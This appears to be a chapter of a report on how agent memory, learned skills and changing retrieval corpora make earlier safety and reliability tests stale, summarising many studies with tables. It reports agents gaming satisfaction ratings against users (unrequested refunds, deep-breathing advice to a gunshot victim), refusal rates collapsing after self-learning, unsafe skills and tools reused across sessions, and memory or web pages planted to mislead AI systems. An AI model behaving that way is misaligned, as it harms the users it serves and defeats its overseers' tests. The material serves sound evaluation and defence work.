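*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that has unintended harmful results. One of its experiments used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distills strategies from its earlier attempts, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through three rounds of learning on 50 ordinary software problems. The researchers then added its saved strategies to the prompt and tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code such as spyware and ransomware.

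| Response to malicious requests | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with a caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Neither | 0.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% |

The "neither" row covers the rest, presumably irrelevant, incomplete or low-quality code. The caution in the last column was an instruction to treat the memories as reference material and decide independently.

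The agent refused 159 of the 160 requests before learning and 87 afterward. Shao and colleagues describe this as a 45% drop, again meaning percentage points, although the relative drop is nearly the same because the starting rate was almost 100%. The earlier result would have poorly predicted the agent's behavior after learning, even though its weights had not changed.

The experiment does not show that the content of the strategies caused the whole drop. Before learning, the prompt was a single line describing the model as a helpful coding assistant. Afterward, it also contained the strategies and a suggestion to learn from previous successful tasks, which made the context longer. The instruction and the stored material therefore changed together, as in the student experiment on sycophancy.

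### Pursuing ratings at the user's expense

The same researchers tested AgentNet's memory design, which saves successful and failed attempts and retrieves relevant ones for a new task. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the model received three past successes and three past failures, followed by a new request.

Shao and colleagues use the term "deployment-time reward hacking" for an agent pursuing a measure of success at the expense of what the user needs. In their customer-service example, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. An agent whose records associate refunds with high scores may then offer one to a customer who never asked for it. In a medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, which had worked well in its records.

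GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all acted against the interests of users or other affected people in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the seven models and Gemini the highest. None of the models failed without memory, but that result may be less informative than it looks. The researchers asked an automated judge whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If they asked the same question about runs without memory, those runs could hardly fail.

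Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, the 40 cases show how models react to a skewed history, but not how often an agent would build one. To examine that, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with Qwen2.5-72B learning from each customer's score, and ran ten probes every ten rounds. Safety was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it favored refunds.

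The simulation covered one scenario with few probes, so it does not show how common such jumps are. But it illustrates a weakness in the view that a reliability record covers all changes made under a tested rule. Testing this agent for 50 rounds would have produced a clean record just before it failed, even though the write function never changed.

#### Code that an agent reuses

Shao and colleagues also gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which the agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks archives, then use it on one containing a file path that leads outside the intended folder.

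On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The stored tool was insecure in 34.5% of tasks, and in another 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for instance by skipping a check. Scanning stored code for vulnerabilities would therefore miss almost half of the failures. These figures do not separate the effect of reuse from the models' general tendency to write insecure code.

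### Over-reliance on past successes

Shao and colleagues suggest that agents refuse less often and pursue ratings because they rely too heavily on past experience without examining it critically. The caution in the SE-Agent test, which was meant to correct this, raised the refusal rate by 12.5 percentage points. A similar caution reduced the average failure rate in the AgentNet cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

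These results fit the explanation, since the same stored material did less harm when the prompt gave it less authority. But SE-Agent's refusal rate was still 32.5 points below its original level. The researchers also suggest that safety training may be so shallow that new material easily erodes it, which could explain why a warning only partly helps.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of these researchers work, published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February 2026. In it, Liu, Yu and colleagues assess risks in newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and conclude that reward hacking and unsafe tool reuse persist and that safety reminders give only superficial protection. They also followed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that taking in other agents' posts may not make an agent less safe.

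### Biased feedback over three rounds

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users reward bad advice. They started each case with a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries, then asked three related questions. The system saved each answer and, in some runs, feedback from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticized caution. In the researchers' illustration, repeated praise for drinking coffee to relieve headaches leads an agent to recommend a dangerous amount.

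The benchmark has 108 advice cases on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 cases where the agent uses tools. The table averages the published failure rates of nine models.

| Cases | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Tool use, no feedback | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Tool use, biased feedback | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

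On the advice questions, saving the agent's replies did not raise the failure rate, but also saving biased feedback raised it by about 10 percentage points by the third round. The misleading entries had a larger effect. Three models failed on 27% to 51% of the first-round questions without memory and 67% to 85% with it.

The tool-use results are much weaker evidence about memory. Two Qwen models failed about as often without memory as with it. Their failure rates rose from round to round in both conditions, probably because the later tasks were harder.

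Written safety guidelines reduced the average failure rate on first-round advice questions to 55.5%. Letting agents correct their memories and search the web was more effective, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate on those questions from 67% to 19%. After three rounds with biased feedback, its failure rate was 30% with both tools and 80% without them. Some of that improvement may come from web search, which gave the agent a source of facts other than its memory.

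### How an unsafe skill reaches a later task

A bad skill causes harm only if an agent writes it, retrieves it in a later task and follows it. Mao and colleagues recorded each step separately. They gave agents 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated between groups of malicious and harmless requests and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Every task began with a clean workspace and an empty conversation, so only the skill library carried over.

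The study tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the final session, and 15 caused harm there. Inspecting only the skill library would have found a problem in every combination, including the six that caused no harm in that session.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the final session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Shao and colleagues found that SE-Agent refused far fewer malicious requests after ordinary bug fixing. These results are compatible because the first study measured harm during harmless requests and the second measured compliance with harmful ones. An agent that learns only from harmless work could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

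In two of the combinations, just three malicious tasks raised the average rate of harm in the final session from 16.0% to 35.3%. Six more raised it only to 41.3%.

The researchers also built SafeEvolve, which deletes unsafe passages when an agent writes a skill and retires skills that agents retrieve in harmful runs. With two learning methods on the OpenClaw platform, it cut harm in the final session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it brought completion back up to 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

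### What agents gain from experience

Skills that a model writes before attempting a task often add little. In *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 207 tasks, many of them in software engineering. GPT-5.5 solved 88 without a skill and 90 with one it had written in advance. Opus 4.8 went from 85 to 90, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 73 to 71.

Feedback made a much larger difference. When the models could revise a failed skill up to five times, they solved 143, 146 and 134 tasks respectively. The researchers checked which instructions the agent followed in a failed run, to help distinguish a wrong instruction from a good one that the agent ignored. However, the models revised each skill on the same task used to score it and stopped at the first success. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra attempts, and the totals do not show how well the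 skills would work on new tasks.

#### Reset, frozen and evolving state

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLink-Bench*, tested whether experience helps with later tasks. They gave five agent programs long sequences of linked tasks under three conditions:

- **Reset:** the workspace and agent state return to their starting point before every task.
- **Frozen:** the agent keeps files and state from earlier tasks, but its learning step is off.
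- **Evolving:** the agent keeps its files and state, and its learning step runs after each task if the program has one.

Knowledge tasks require facts, preferences or rules, some of which appeared only in earlier tasks. Skill tasks, such as coding and data analysis, repeat the same kind of problem with different details. The table shows average scores out of 100 with GPT-6.1 Terra.

| Agent program | Knowledge: reset | Knowledge: frozen | Knowledge: evolving | Skill: reset | Skill: frozen | Skill: evolving |
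|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 51.0 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 57.2 | 50.7 |
| Prime Agent | 52.4 | 63.0 | 85.9 | 35.6 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | 77.5 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| OpenCode | 45.3 | 81.7 | 87.0 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| Codex | 81.2 | 91.0 | 87.6 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |

Keeping state helped all five programs on knowledge tasks, as expected when a later task depends on a rule from an earlier one. It made almost no difference to three of them on skill tasks. Turning on learning raised Prime Agent's knowledge score by 23 points but slightly lowered its skill score. It lowered Adaptive Auto-Harness's knowledge score by 3 points and raised its skill score by almost 8.

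Smaller differences may not come from learning. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenCode and DeepSeek Harness had no active learning step, yet scored 6.0 and 7.7 points higher on skill tasks under the evolving condition than under the frozen one. Hermes scored 13.9 points higher, although its recorded learning state never changed. The researchers had no repeated runs to estimate chance variation from, so the 8-point gain for Adaptive Auto-Harness is weak evidence of learning. Prime Agent's gain on knowledge tasks is more convincing because it was larger and appeared in 19 of 20 task sequences.

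An average over all tasks can also understate how much an agent has learned. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Adaptive Auto-Harness scored only 1.2 points higher with learning across all skill tasks, but 13.3 points higher on the unseen tasks that tested each skill at the end. An operator who wants to know whether learning helps should score those final tasks separately.

### Held-out tasks and changed rules

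*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared learning agents with a baseline agent that did the same tasks without saving anything. The tasks were simulated trading decisions, partly built from real cryptocurrency prices. Each agent had five learning episodes. The researchers tested a read-only snapshot of the agent before the first episode and after each one, using test episodes that it could not learn from.

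The gain after k learning episodes is the average difference in score:

G(k) = E[Y(k) − Y₀(k)]

Y(k) is the learning agent's score, Y₀(k) is the baseline's score on the same test, and E is the average over tests. Subtracting the baseline removes changes that would have happened without learning.

To measure adaptation, the researchers taught the agents one market pattern for three episodes and then changed it. They tested the new pattern before the agents had seen it, and again after one and two episodes of experience with it. The adaptation after j episodes is:

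R(j) = E[(Y(3 + j) − Y(3)) − (Y₀(3 + j) − Y₀(3))]

The table shows four of the nine methods they compared with the baseline. Positive numbers favor the learning agent.

| Method | Gain on similar tasks | Gain under changed conditions | Adaptation after one episode | Adaptation after two episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | +0.67 | +0.28 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | −0.58 | +0.41 |
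| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 | +0.54 | +0.62 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | +0.47 | +0.72 |

SkillBoost, which several of the same researchers developed, had the largest gains on held-out tasks, but its advantage shrank by two-thirds when conditions changed. SkillOpt and SkillGrad did better than the baseline on familiar kinds of tasks but worse when conditions changed. A test that resembles the agent's recent work could therefore make its learning look more useful than it is.

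None of the adaptation results was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so SkillOpt's change from −0.58 to +0.41 could be slow adaptation or chance. The experiment did not establish that any method adapts reliably within two episodes, and was too short to show how many episodes an agent would need.

Learning unrelated tasks sometimes damaged earlier skills. SkillOpt's score on an earlier skill fell in 20.8% of tests, compared with 23.6% for the baseline, whose results also varied from run to run. But when scores did fall, SkillOpt lost an average of 5.6 points and the baseline lost 3.1, a difference that counting the drops alone would not show.

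### Checking a revised skill against old attempts

One safeguard is to test a proposed skill before saving it. Lin and colleagues found that stricter acceptance rules cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed a better version in 16.5% of decisions. With or without those rules, the validation results agreed with performance on held-out tasks only about 56% of the time.

The system in *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a record of past attempts. It gives each skill a description, a procedure, a version number and, once there is enough evidence, a rubric. The rubric lists things a program can check in an attempt's log, such as required steps and forbidden actions. The rubric may be too loose if an attempt passes it but the task fails, or too strict if an attempt fails it but the task succeeds, and either result can prompt a revision.

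Before saving the revision, the system applies the old and new rubrics to the same stored attempts and treats each verdict as a prediction of success. The revision must do at least as well on three measures:

- **Disagreement:** the share of attempts where the rubric's verdict differs from the actual outcome.
- **False negatives:** the share of successful attempts that the rubric fails.
- **Balanced accuracy:** the average of two shares, the successful attempts that pass and the unsuccessful attempts that fail.

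In one case, a rubric treated any two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck, and so failed some successful attempts. The revised rubric raised the limit to three but still failed two-thirds of the successful attempts. It passed the check because the check only requires a revision to be no worse than the version it replaces.

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 95.3% of the time with this check and 75.0% without it. The version without the check saved 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one measure worse. Training also changed the model's weights, so the libraries may not explain the whole difference. When Ma and colleagues held the trained model fixed, it succeeded 78.6% of the time with no skills, 89.0% with the original library and 95.3% with the final one.

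The check has important gaps. It applies to revisions and to the first rubric for a skill, but a newly added skill goes into use immediately, before it has a rubric. The check also only rescores old logs instead of running the agent with the revised procedure, so it cannot show what the agent would do differently. It also measures success by the outcome of the task. If the outcome for a customer-service agent were a high rating, an unjustified refund that earned one would count as evidence in the skill's favor.

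#### When the old attempts are wrong

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that past attempts can also mislead the check after the environment changes. The calendar service from the first section, for example, renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". Suppose the system has stored eight successful attempts from before the change and two failures from after it, all using "attendees". The current rubric requires "attendees", and a proposed revision requires "guests".

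| Measure | Current rubric: "attendees" | Revised rubric: "guests" |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 2/10 | 8/10 |
| False negatives | 0/8 | 8/8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The revision is correct for the new service, but the check rejects it because it fails on all eight cases that succeeded before the change. An agent with more past successes would have even more evidence counted against the correction.

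Ma and colleagues suggest giving older attempts less weight. An operator who knew the date of the change could discard everything before it, but that would leave two failures and no successful attempt under the new rule. The agent would need to try "guests" and save the results before the check had good evidence for the revision.

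## Retrieval corpora that change beneath a tested agent

An agent changes its skills as it works, but a retrieval corpus can change even while the agent is idle. Other people edit the documents, and an operator can reorganize the search.

### From a document to an answer

Most agents that answer from documents use a pipeline with five steps:

1. A program splits each document into passages, such as paragraphs.
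2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The program stores the vectors in a retrieval index.
4. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the search returns the passages with the closest vectors, for instance the top five.
5. The program puts those passages into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

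Some systems match words instead of vectors, but the other steps are much the same. In the response formula, steps 1 to 3 build M(t) and step 4 is r.

The simplest way to change the search results is to add, edit or delete a document. Deletions can take time to show up in search, and *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that several AI search services kept citing pages after they were deleted. Splitting the same documents differently can also change the results. If a hotel limit and its exceptions end up in separate passages, the search may return the limit alone. A new embedding model gives every passage a new vector, so different passages may lie closest to the question.

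Even rebuilding the index from the same vectors can change which passages are retrieved. Comparing a question with millions of vectors is slow, so many systems use an approximate index that checks only the most likely matches. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) describes how building such an index can involve chance. One common type links the vectors in a partly random graph, and another sorts them into groups from a random starting point, so two builds can miss different passages.

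#### A correct passage that drops out

Suppose an employee asks for the hotel limit in Munich. The agent's search returns five passages, and the one with the correct limit ranks third. Colleagues then upload three documents about Munich hotels, and all three score higher than the correct passage.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to book a hotel | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
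| Munich trade fair hotels (new) | 0.87 | – | 2 |
| Draft of next year's hotel limits (new) | 0.86 | – | 3 |
| Tips for visiting the Munich office | 0.84 | 2 | 4 |
| Minutes of a meeting on Munich hotels (new) | 0.83 | – | 5 |
| **Current hotel limits** | 0.81 | 3 | **6** |
| Meal allowances | 0.77 | 4 | 7 |
| Train travel | 0.74 | 5 | 8 |

The correct passage is still in the corpus, unchanged, but the search no longer returns it, so the agent may answer with the limit from the draft. If the search returns k passages, a passage at rank r stays in the results until more than k − r better matches are added. Here k − r is 2, so it takes three new documents to push the passage out. Zhu and colleagues measured the same kind of interference in agents' own memories.

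### The same questions with a larger corpus

In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) enlarged the corpus but kept the model, prompt and search method fixed. They divided FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, into seven parts. A DeepSeek model answered 400 factual questions using the top eight documents from one part, then the top eight from all seven combined. They ran each question twice with each corpus to measure how much the answers varied when nothing had changed.

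Ning and Li subtract that ordinary variation:

excess change = disagreement between corpora − disagreement within the same corpus

Answers from different corpora disagreed in substance 21.1% of the time, and repeated answers from the same corpus disagreed 10.9% of the time, a difference of about 10.25 percentage points. A tester who asked each question only once per corpus would have attributed the full 21.1% to the change of corpus, about twice that difference.

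The researchers also counted stable flips, which are questions that got one answer both times with the small corpus and another both times with the large one. They repeated the experiment with a second set of questions, and with a larger DeepSeek model on 100 of the original questions.

| Test | Excess change (points) | Stable flips | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 10.25 | 40 of 400 | −1.50 |
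| Second set of questions | 2.1 | 5 of 200 | +1.25 |
| Larger model | 8.75 | 6 of 100 | +3.00 |

The agent first named Darth Vader's ship as the *Devastator*, which matched the reference answer, and later as the *Executor*, a different ship. Another answer changed from "unknown" to the correct name of an actress. Gains and losses like these largely cancel out in an accuracy score. A company that had checked all 400 answers one by one would have found about 40 consistently different, although the accuracy score had barely changed.

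Part of this concealment comes from strict scoring. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from minor formatting, and in 35 of the 40 flips none of the four answers matched. More lenient scoring might have detected some of those changes. The corpus was also a poor fit for the questions, since the model scored slightly higher with no documents. The experiment added the seven parts in one fixed order, so 10 points is not a general rate for corpus growth.

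Still, most answers survived even though, on average, only 1.2 of the eight retrieved documents were the same for both corpora. *Still Fresh?* (2026) also suggests that not every update does damage. It checked whether a 2025 snapshot of software documentation still supported the 640 facts needed to answer 203 programming questions from 2023 and 2024, and found support for 639 of them. The evidence was still in the corpus, but a search could rank it too low for the model to see.

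### Harmless documents and harmful questions

Retrieved documents can also affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Mistral. The researchers retrieved five passages for each question from about 20 million paragraphs and used an automated judge to label the answers.

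Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with documents than without them. The table separates questions for which all five passages were safe from those with at least one unsafe passage.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
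| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Gemma's low rates are partly misleading because it often failed to find answers in the documents and refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were there.

Only 5.3% of the questions retrieved an unsafe passage, so Llama-3-8B's overall rate with documents was:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

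If the corpus changed so that 20% of the questions retrieved an unsafe passage, the same sum would give a rate of roughly 12.6%. This assumes that the two conditional rates stay the same, which they might not, because most of the unsafe passages in the experiment were about malware.

An and colleagues found two ways safe documents led to unsafe answers. Sometimes a model repurposed the information, turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Sometimes it added dangerous details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarizing sources. But their comparison changed the instructions along with the documents, so both changes may have contributed to the unsafe answers.

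#### Which documents make the difference

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) varied the documents more systematically. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The models received no documents, unrelated documents, documents on the same topic without the answer, or a set that included the answer. The table shows how often each model answered accurately.

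| Model | No documents | Unrelated documents | Same topic, no answer | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Accuracy does not measure harm, and three automated judges flagged fewer answers as unsafe than these figures might suggest, but the pattern was similar. All five models were safest with unrelated documents, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the results of An and colleagues. Related documents without the answer clearly increased harmful responses only in Qwen. Qwen refused one question about a chemical agent when it had no documents. With related documents, it wrote that they didn't contain the answer, then listed the steps anyway.

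The last two columns roughly show the effect of adding a relevant encyclopedia article to a corpus. Accurate answers to harmful questions rose by 28 to 72 percentage points, with the model unchanged. Many of the earlier refusals occurred because the documents lacked the information, and such refusals may disappear once it is added. A reliability record for safety should therefore separate refusals caused by missing information from refusals made because the question is harmful.

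Testing a model without documents only partly predicts how safe it will be with them. Phi was the safest of the five both with and without retrieval, but Qwen went from third safest without retrieval to least safe with related documents. The study tested the models' own safeguards, and a deployed system might also filter the documents or the answers.

### Assistants that search the live web

An assistant with web search uses a corpus that millions of people edit. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests leading chatbots by asking them about false claims in the news. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), it reported that the chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard linked the rise to web search, saying that chatbots that once declined to answer now drew on unreliable pages.

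Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that during that year developers gave the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer prompts. The combined failure rate in NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025), which counts both false answers and refusals, fell from 49% to 35%. The table adds results from the July 2025 edition of NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The table's last row divides false answers by all answers, excluding refusals.

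| Response | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |
| False answers as a share of all answers | 26% | 21% | 35% |

On this measure, the chatbots did slightly better in July 2025 than a year earlier, then much worse in August. They already answered 95% of prompts in July, so a greater willingness to answer explains little of the worse result in August. Changes in the news may explain more, since NewsGuard tests claims that are circulating at the time. It attributed the high rate in the June 2025 edition of its monitor to a surge of breaking news, and the combined failure rate then fell from 40% to 25% in a month. Because the results can change that much in a month, we can't learn much about the effect of web search by comparing two Augusts.

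According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, but a year later it repeated almost half. Turning on web search cannot explain the decline, because Perplexity was already built around search in 2024.

More recent results are somewhat better, though the audits used different claims and scoring, so they don't form a single trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for January 2026, across 11 chatbots and 10 false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false narratives. They failed outright less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing if every relevant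 result on the first page repeated the falsehood.

#### Planted pages

An agent that reads open sources can also take in material planted for AI systems to find, even if the people who planted it have no access to the agent. In May 2025, chatbots failed to counter false claims from the Pravda network 24% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard describes the network as a Russian operation designed to influence AI models. The 24% includes cases where a chatbot gave no answer, and a false claim could have come from a model's training instead of its search.

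Publishing a correction does not reliably fix chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after it published corrections, and multiple models gave misinformation both times.

#### Turning search on, and the web changing afterward

A tester has to ask the same questions with and without search to measure its effect. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 15 models and more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Web search brought moderate gains overall. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that OpenAI's models improved, while Google's rarely found useful sources.

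Search therefore helped on older claims with published fact-checks, but it may help less with new rumors. NPR cites a working paper by the political persuasion researcher Morgan Wack, which found more errors when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

Measuring the effect of a changing web requires a second date. If F is the failure rate, the two effects are:

effect of search at time t = F(on, t) − F(off, t)

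effect of later changes = [F(on, t₂) − F(on, t₁)] − [F(off, t₂) − F(off, t₁)]

Suppose an assistant without search fails on 30% of questions in both January and June, while with search its failure rate rises from 20% to 28%. Search reduces failures by 10 points in January but only 2 in June. The runs without search can show whether the model changed. If their failure rate had also risen by 5 points, only 3 points of the 8-point increase with search would be attributable to changes in the web and the search system.

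The NewsGuard figures cannot support this calculation. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) came closer to holding the model fixed. For 90 days, Chen and Koudas sent the same 651 questions about home internet service to the same named models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, with search on. In each successive two-week period, they measured how often each page was cited compared with other pages on the same website.

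For ChatGPT, periods two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation in these counts, and periods ten weeks apart shared 14%. Gemini's figures were 47% and 29%. Perplexity's fell from 22% to zero, but it cited no pages in 96% of its answers. By the end, the assistants were relying on a noticeably different mix of pages. The study measured citations, so it does not show whether the answers became less accurate. Changes to the web may not be the only cause, because the systems write new search queries for every answer.

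Some of the variation between runs is due to chance. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) repeated its queries after two months. Google's AI Overviews shared 18% of pages with the first run, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. The study also asked questions that could be answered yes, no or neither. In the least stable cases, 27% of answers changed within five minutes and 28% within a day. The web changes little in five minutes, so someone who runs a test only once a day could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of new pages.

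### Is the corpus part of the agent?

One can argue that a corpus is part of the world and not part of the agent. If a company lowers its hotel limit from €180 to €150 and someone updates the policy, a good agent should change its answer, and one that still answered €180 would have become less reliable. On this view, which treats state as input, the January record still applies because the agent still reads the current policy and reports it, as it did in the test.

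This argument is convincing when the facts change. But in the Munich example the hotel limit stayed the same and the agent lost track of it, and Darth Vader's ship was the same before and after Ning and Li enlarged their corpus. The corpus and index also determine what information reaches the model, and the operator often decides how they select it. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the correct answer changed as well as whether the agent's answer did. Some questions have no single correct answer. Ning and Li's question about the top three horses in the Grand National didn't specify a year, and their agent switched from the 2013 race to the 2019 one.

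The safety results are harder to reconcile with the argument. A new encyclopedia article may be accurate and useful to most readers, but the operator would not want it to make the agent give instructions for a crime when it would otherwise have refused. Even if the article is part of the agent's environment and not the agent itself, the old safety record still applies after the article is added only if the tests included articles of that kind.

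#### An index that an operator can freeze

A company that controls its index can save the documents, splitting rules, embedding model and finished index together as a snapshot, test the agent on it, and serve the same snapshot to users. The reliability record then applies to a known corpus, and the company can run the same probes on an updated index before switching to it. Ning and Li recommend comparing old and new indexes as carefully as two versions of a model.

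A frozen index goes out of date. If the hotel limit changes on Monday and the company updates its index on Friday, the agent gives the wrong limit for four days. The company could shorten the delay by applying small edits immediately and testing only larger changes first. To test whether the agent handles changing facts as intended, it could also edit a few documents in a test copy and check that the agent's answers change to match.

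Curating the documents can also improve the answers. When DeVerna and colleagues gave models a database of PolitiFact summaries, the best setup's macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over PolitiFact's six ratings) rose from 0.27 to 0.90. That is close to a best case, because the database contained the fact-checks the models were trying to reproduce.

The newest document is the wrong one for some questions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on legal questions whose answers depended on the law at a particular time. On questions about law that had since been amended, models with web search did better on recent cases than on older ones, probably because search tends to return current versions of a statute. The paper recommends a curated collection that keeps each version of a law with its dates.

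#### A web that nobody can freeze

Nobody can save a copy of the whole web or make a search company keep last month's ranking, but a tester can save the pages an assistant retrieved and give them to the model again. This helps show whether the model misread its sources, although it doesn't show what later searches will find.

Testing can also change the system. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said some of its answers had already been updated. Testers would now learn little from repeating those queries about how either product handles a new falsehood, so they need to keep some test queries private.

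An operator can still build a reliability record for a web-searching agent by testing it on many dates, with new claims as well as repeated ones. The record estimates how the agent performs under the conditions that occurred during testing. Results from a quiet month may be a poor guide to the agent's performance in the first days of a war, when false reports can spread before reliable ones exist.

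## Version histories for agent memory

A company can freeze its document index and test the frozen copy, but an agent's memory keeps changing while the agent works. An operator needs a history of those changes to recover the memory the agent had when it gave an old answer. ChatGPT users have no such history for the profile that ChatGPT rewrites in the background. Developers who build their own agents have more options, including Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents.

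### Memory stores as folders

In this service, a memory store is a collection of text documents. When a developer attaches a store to a session, it appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. The agent reads and edits the documents with the same tools it uses for other files. Attaching a store also changes the system prompt, because the service adds a note with the folder's location, the store's description and any instructions for using it.

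Anthropic saves an immutable version for each change to a document. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the version records whether the change created, modified or deleted the document, and which session, user, service account or API key made it. If an agent's note about a customer turns out to be wrong, the developer can look up the session that produced it.

Most versions also have a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, which developers can use to avoid overwriting others' changes. Suppose a developer reads a note, and an agent adds a line to it before the developer saves a correction. If the developer's request includes the hash of the text they read, the service rejects the correction because the hash no longer matches. The developer can then reread the note and try again.

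A session can have up to eight stores, and the developer can make any of them read-only. A company might keep its policies in a read-only store and give each customer a separate store that the agent can edit. Anthropic warns that malicious text in a web page or message could cause an agent to write harmful content into an editable store, where later sessions would read it as trusted memory. Read-only access prevents a session from writing to the store, but another session with write access can still change it.

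Developers can also redact an old version, which blanks its text, path, size and hash but keeps the record of who made the change and when. They cannot redact the current version until they have replaced it or deleted the document.

### Rebuilding an earlier store

The service has no dedicated restore command. To undo a change to one document, a developer retrieves the old version and writes its text back, which creates a new version. An ordinary read always returns the latest version.

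Restoring a whole store takes more work, because each version covers a change to a single document. A developer who wanted the store as it stood at noon on June 1 could rebuild it in three steps:

1. For each document, find the last version written before that time.
2. Leave out any document whose last change was a deletion.
3. Copy the remaining texts into a new store, using the paths they had then.

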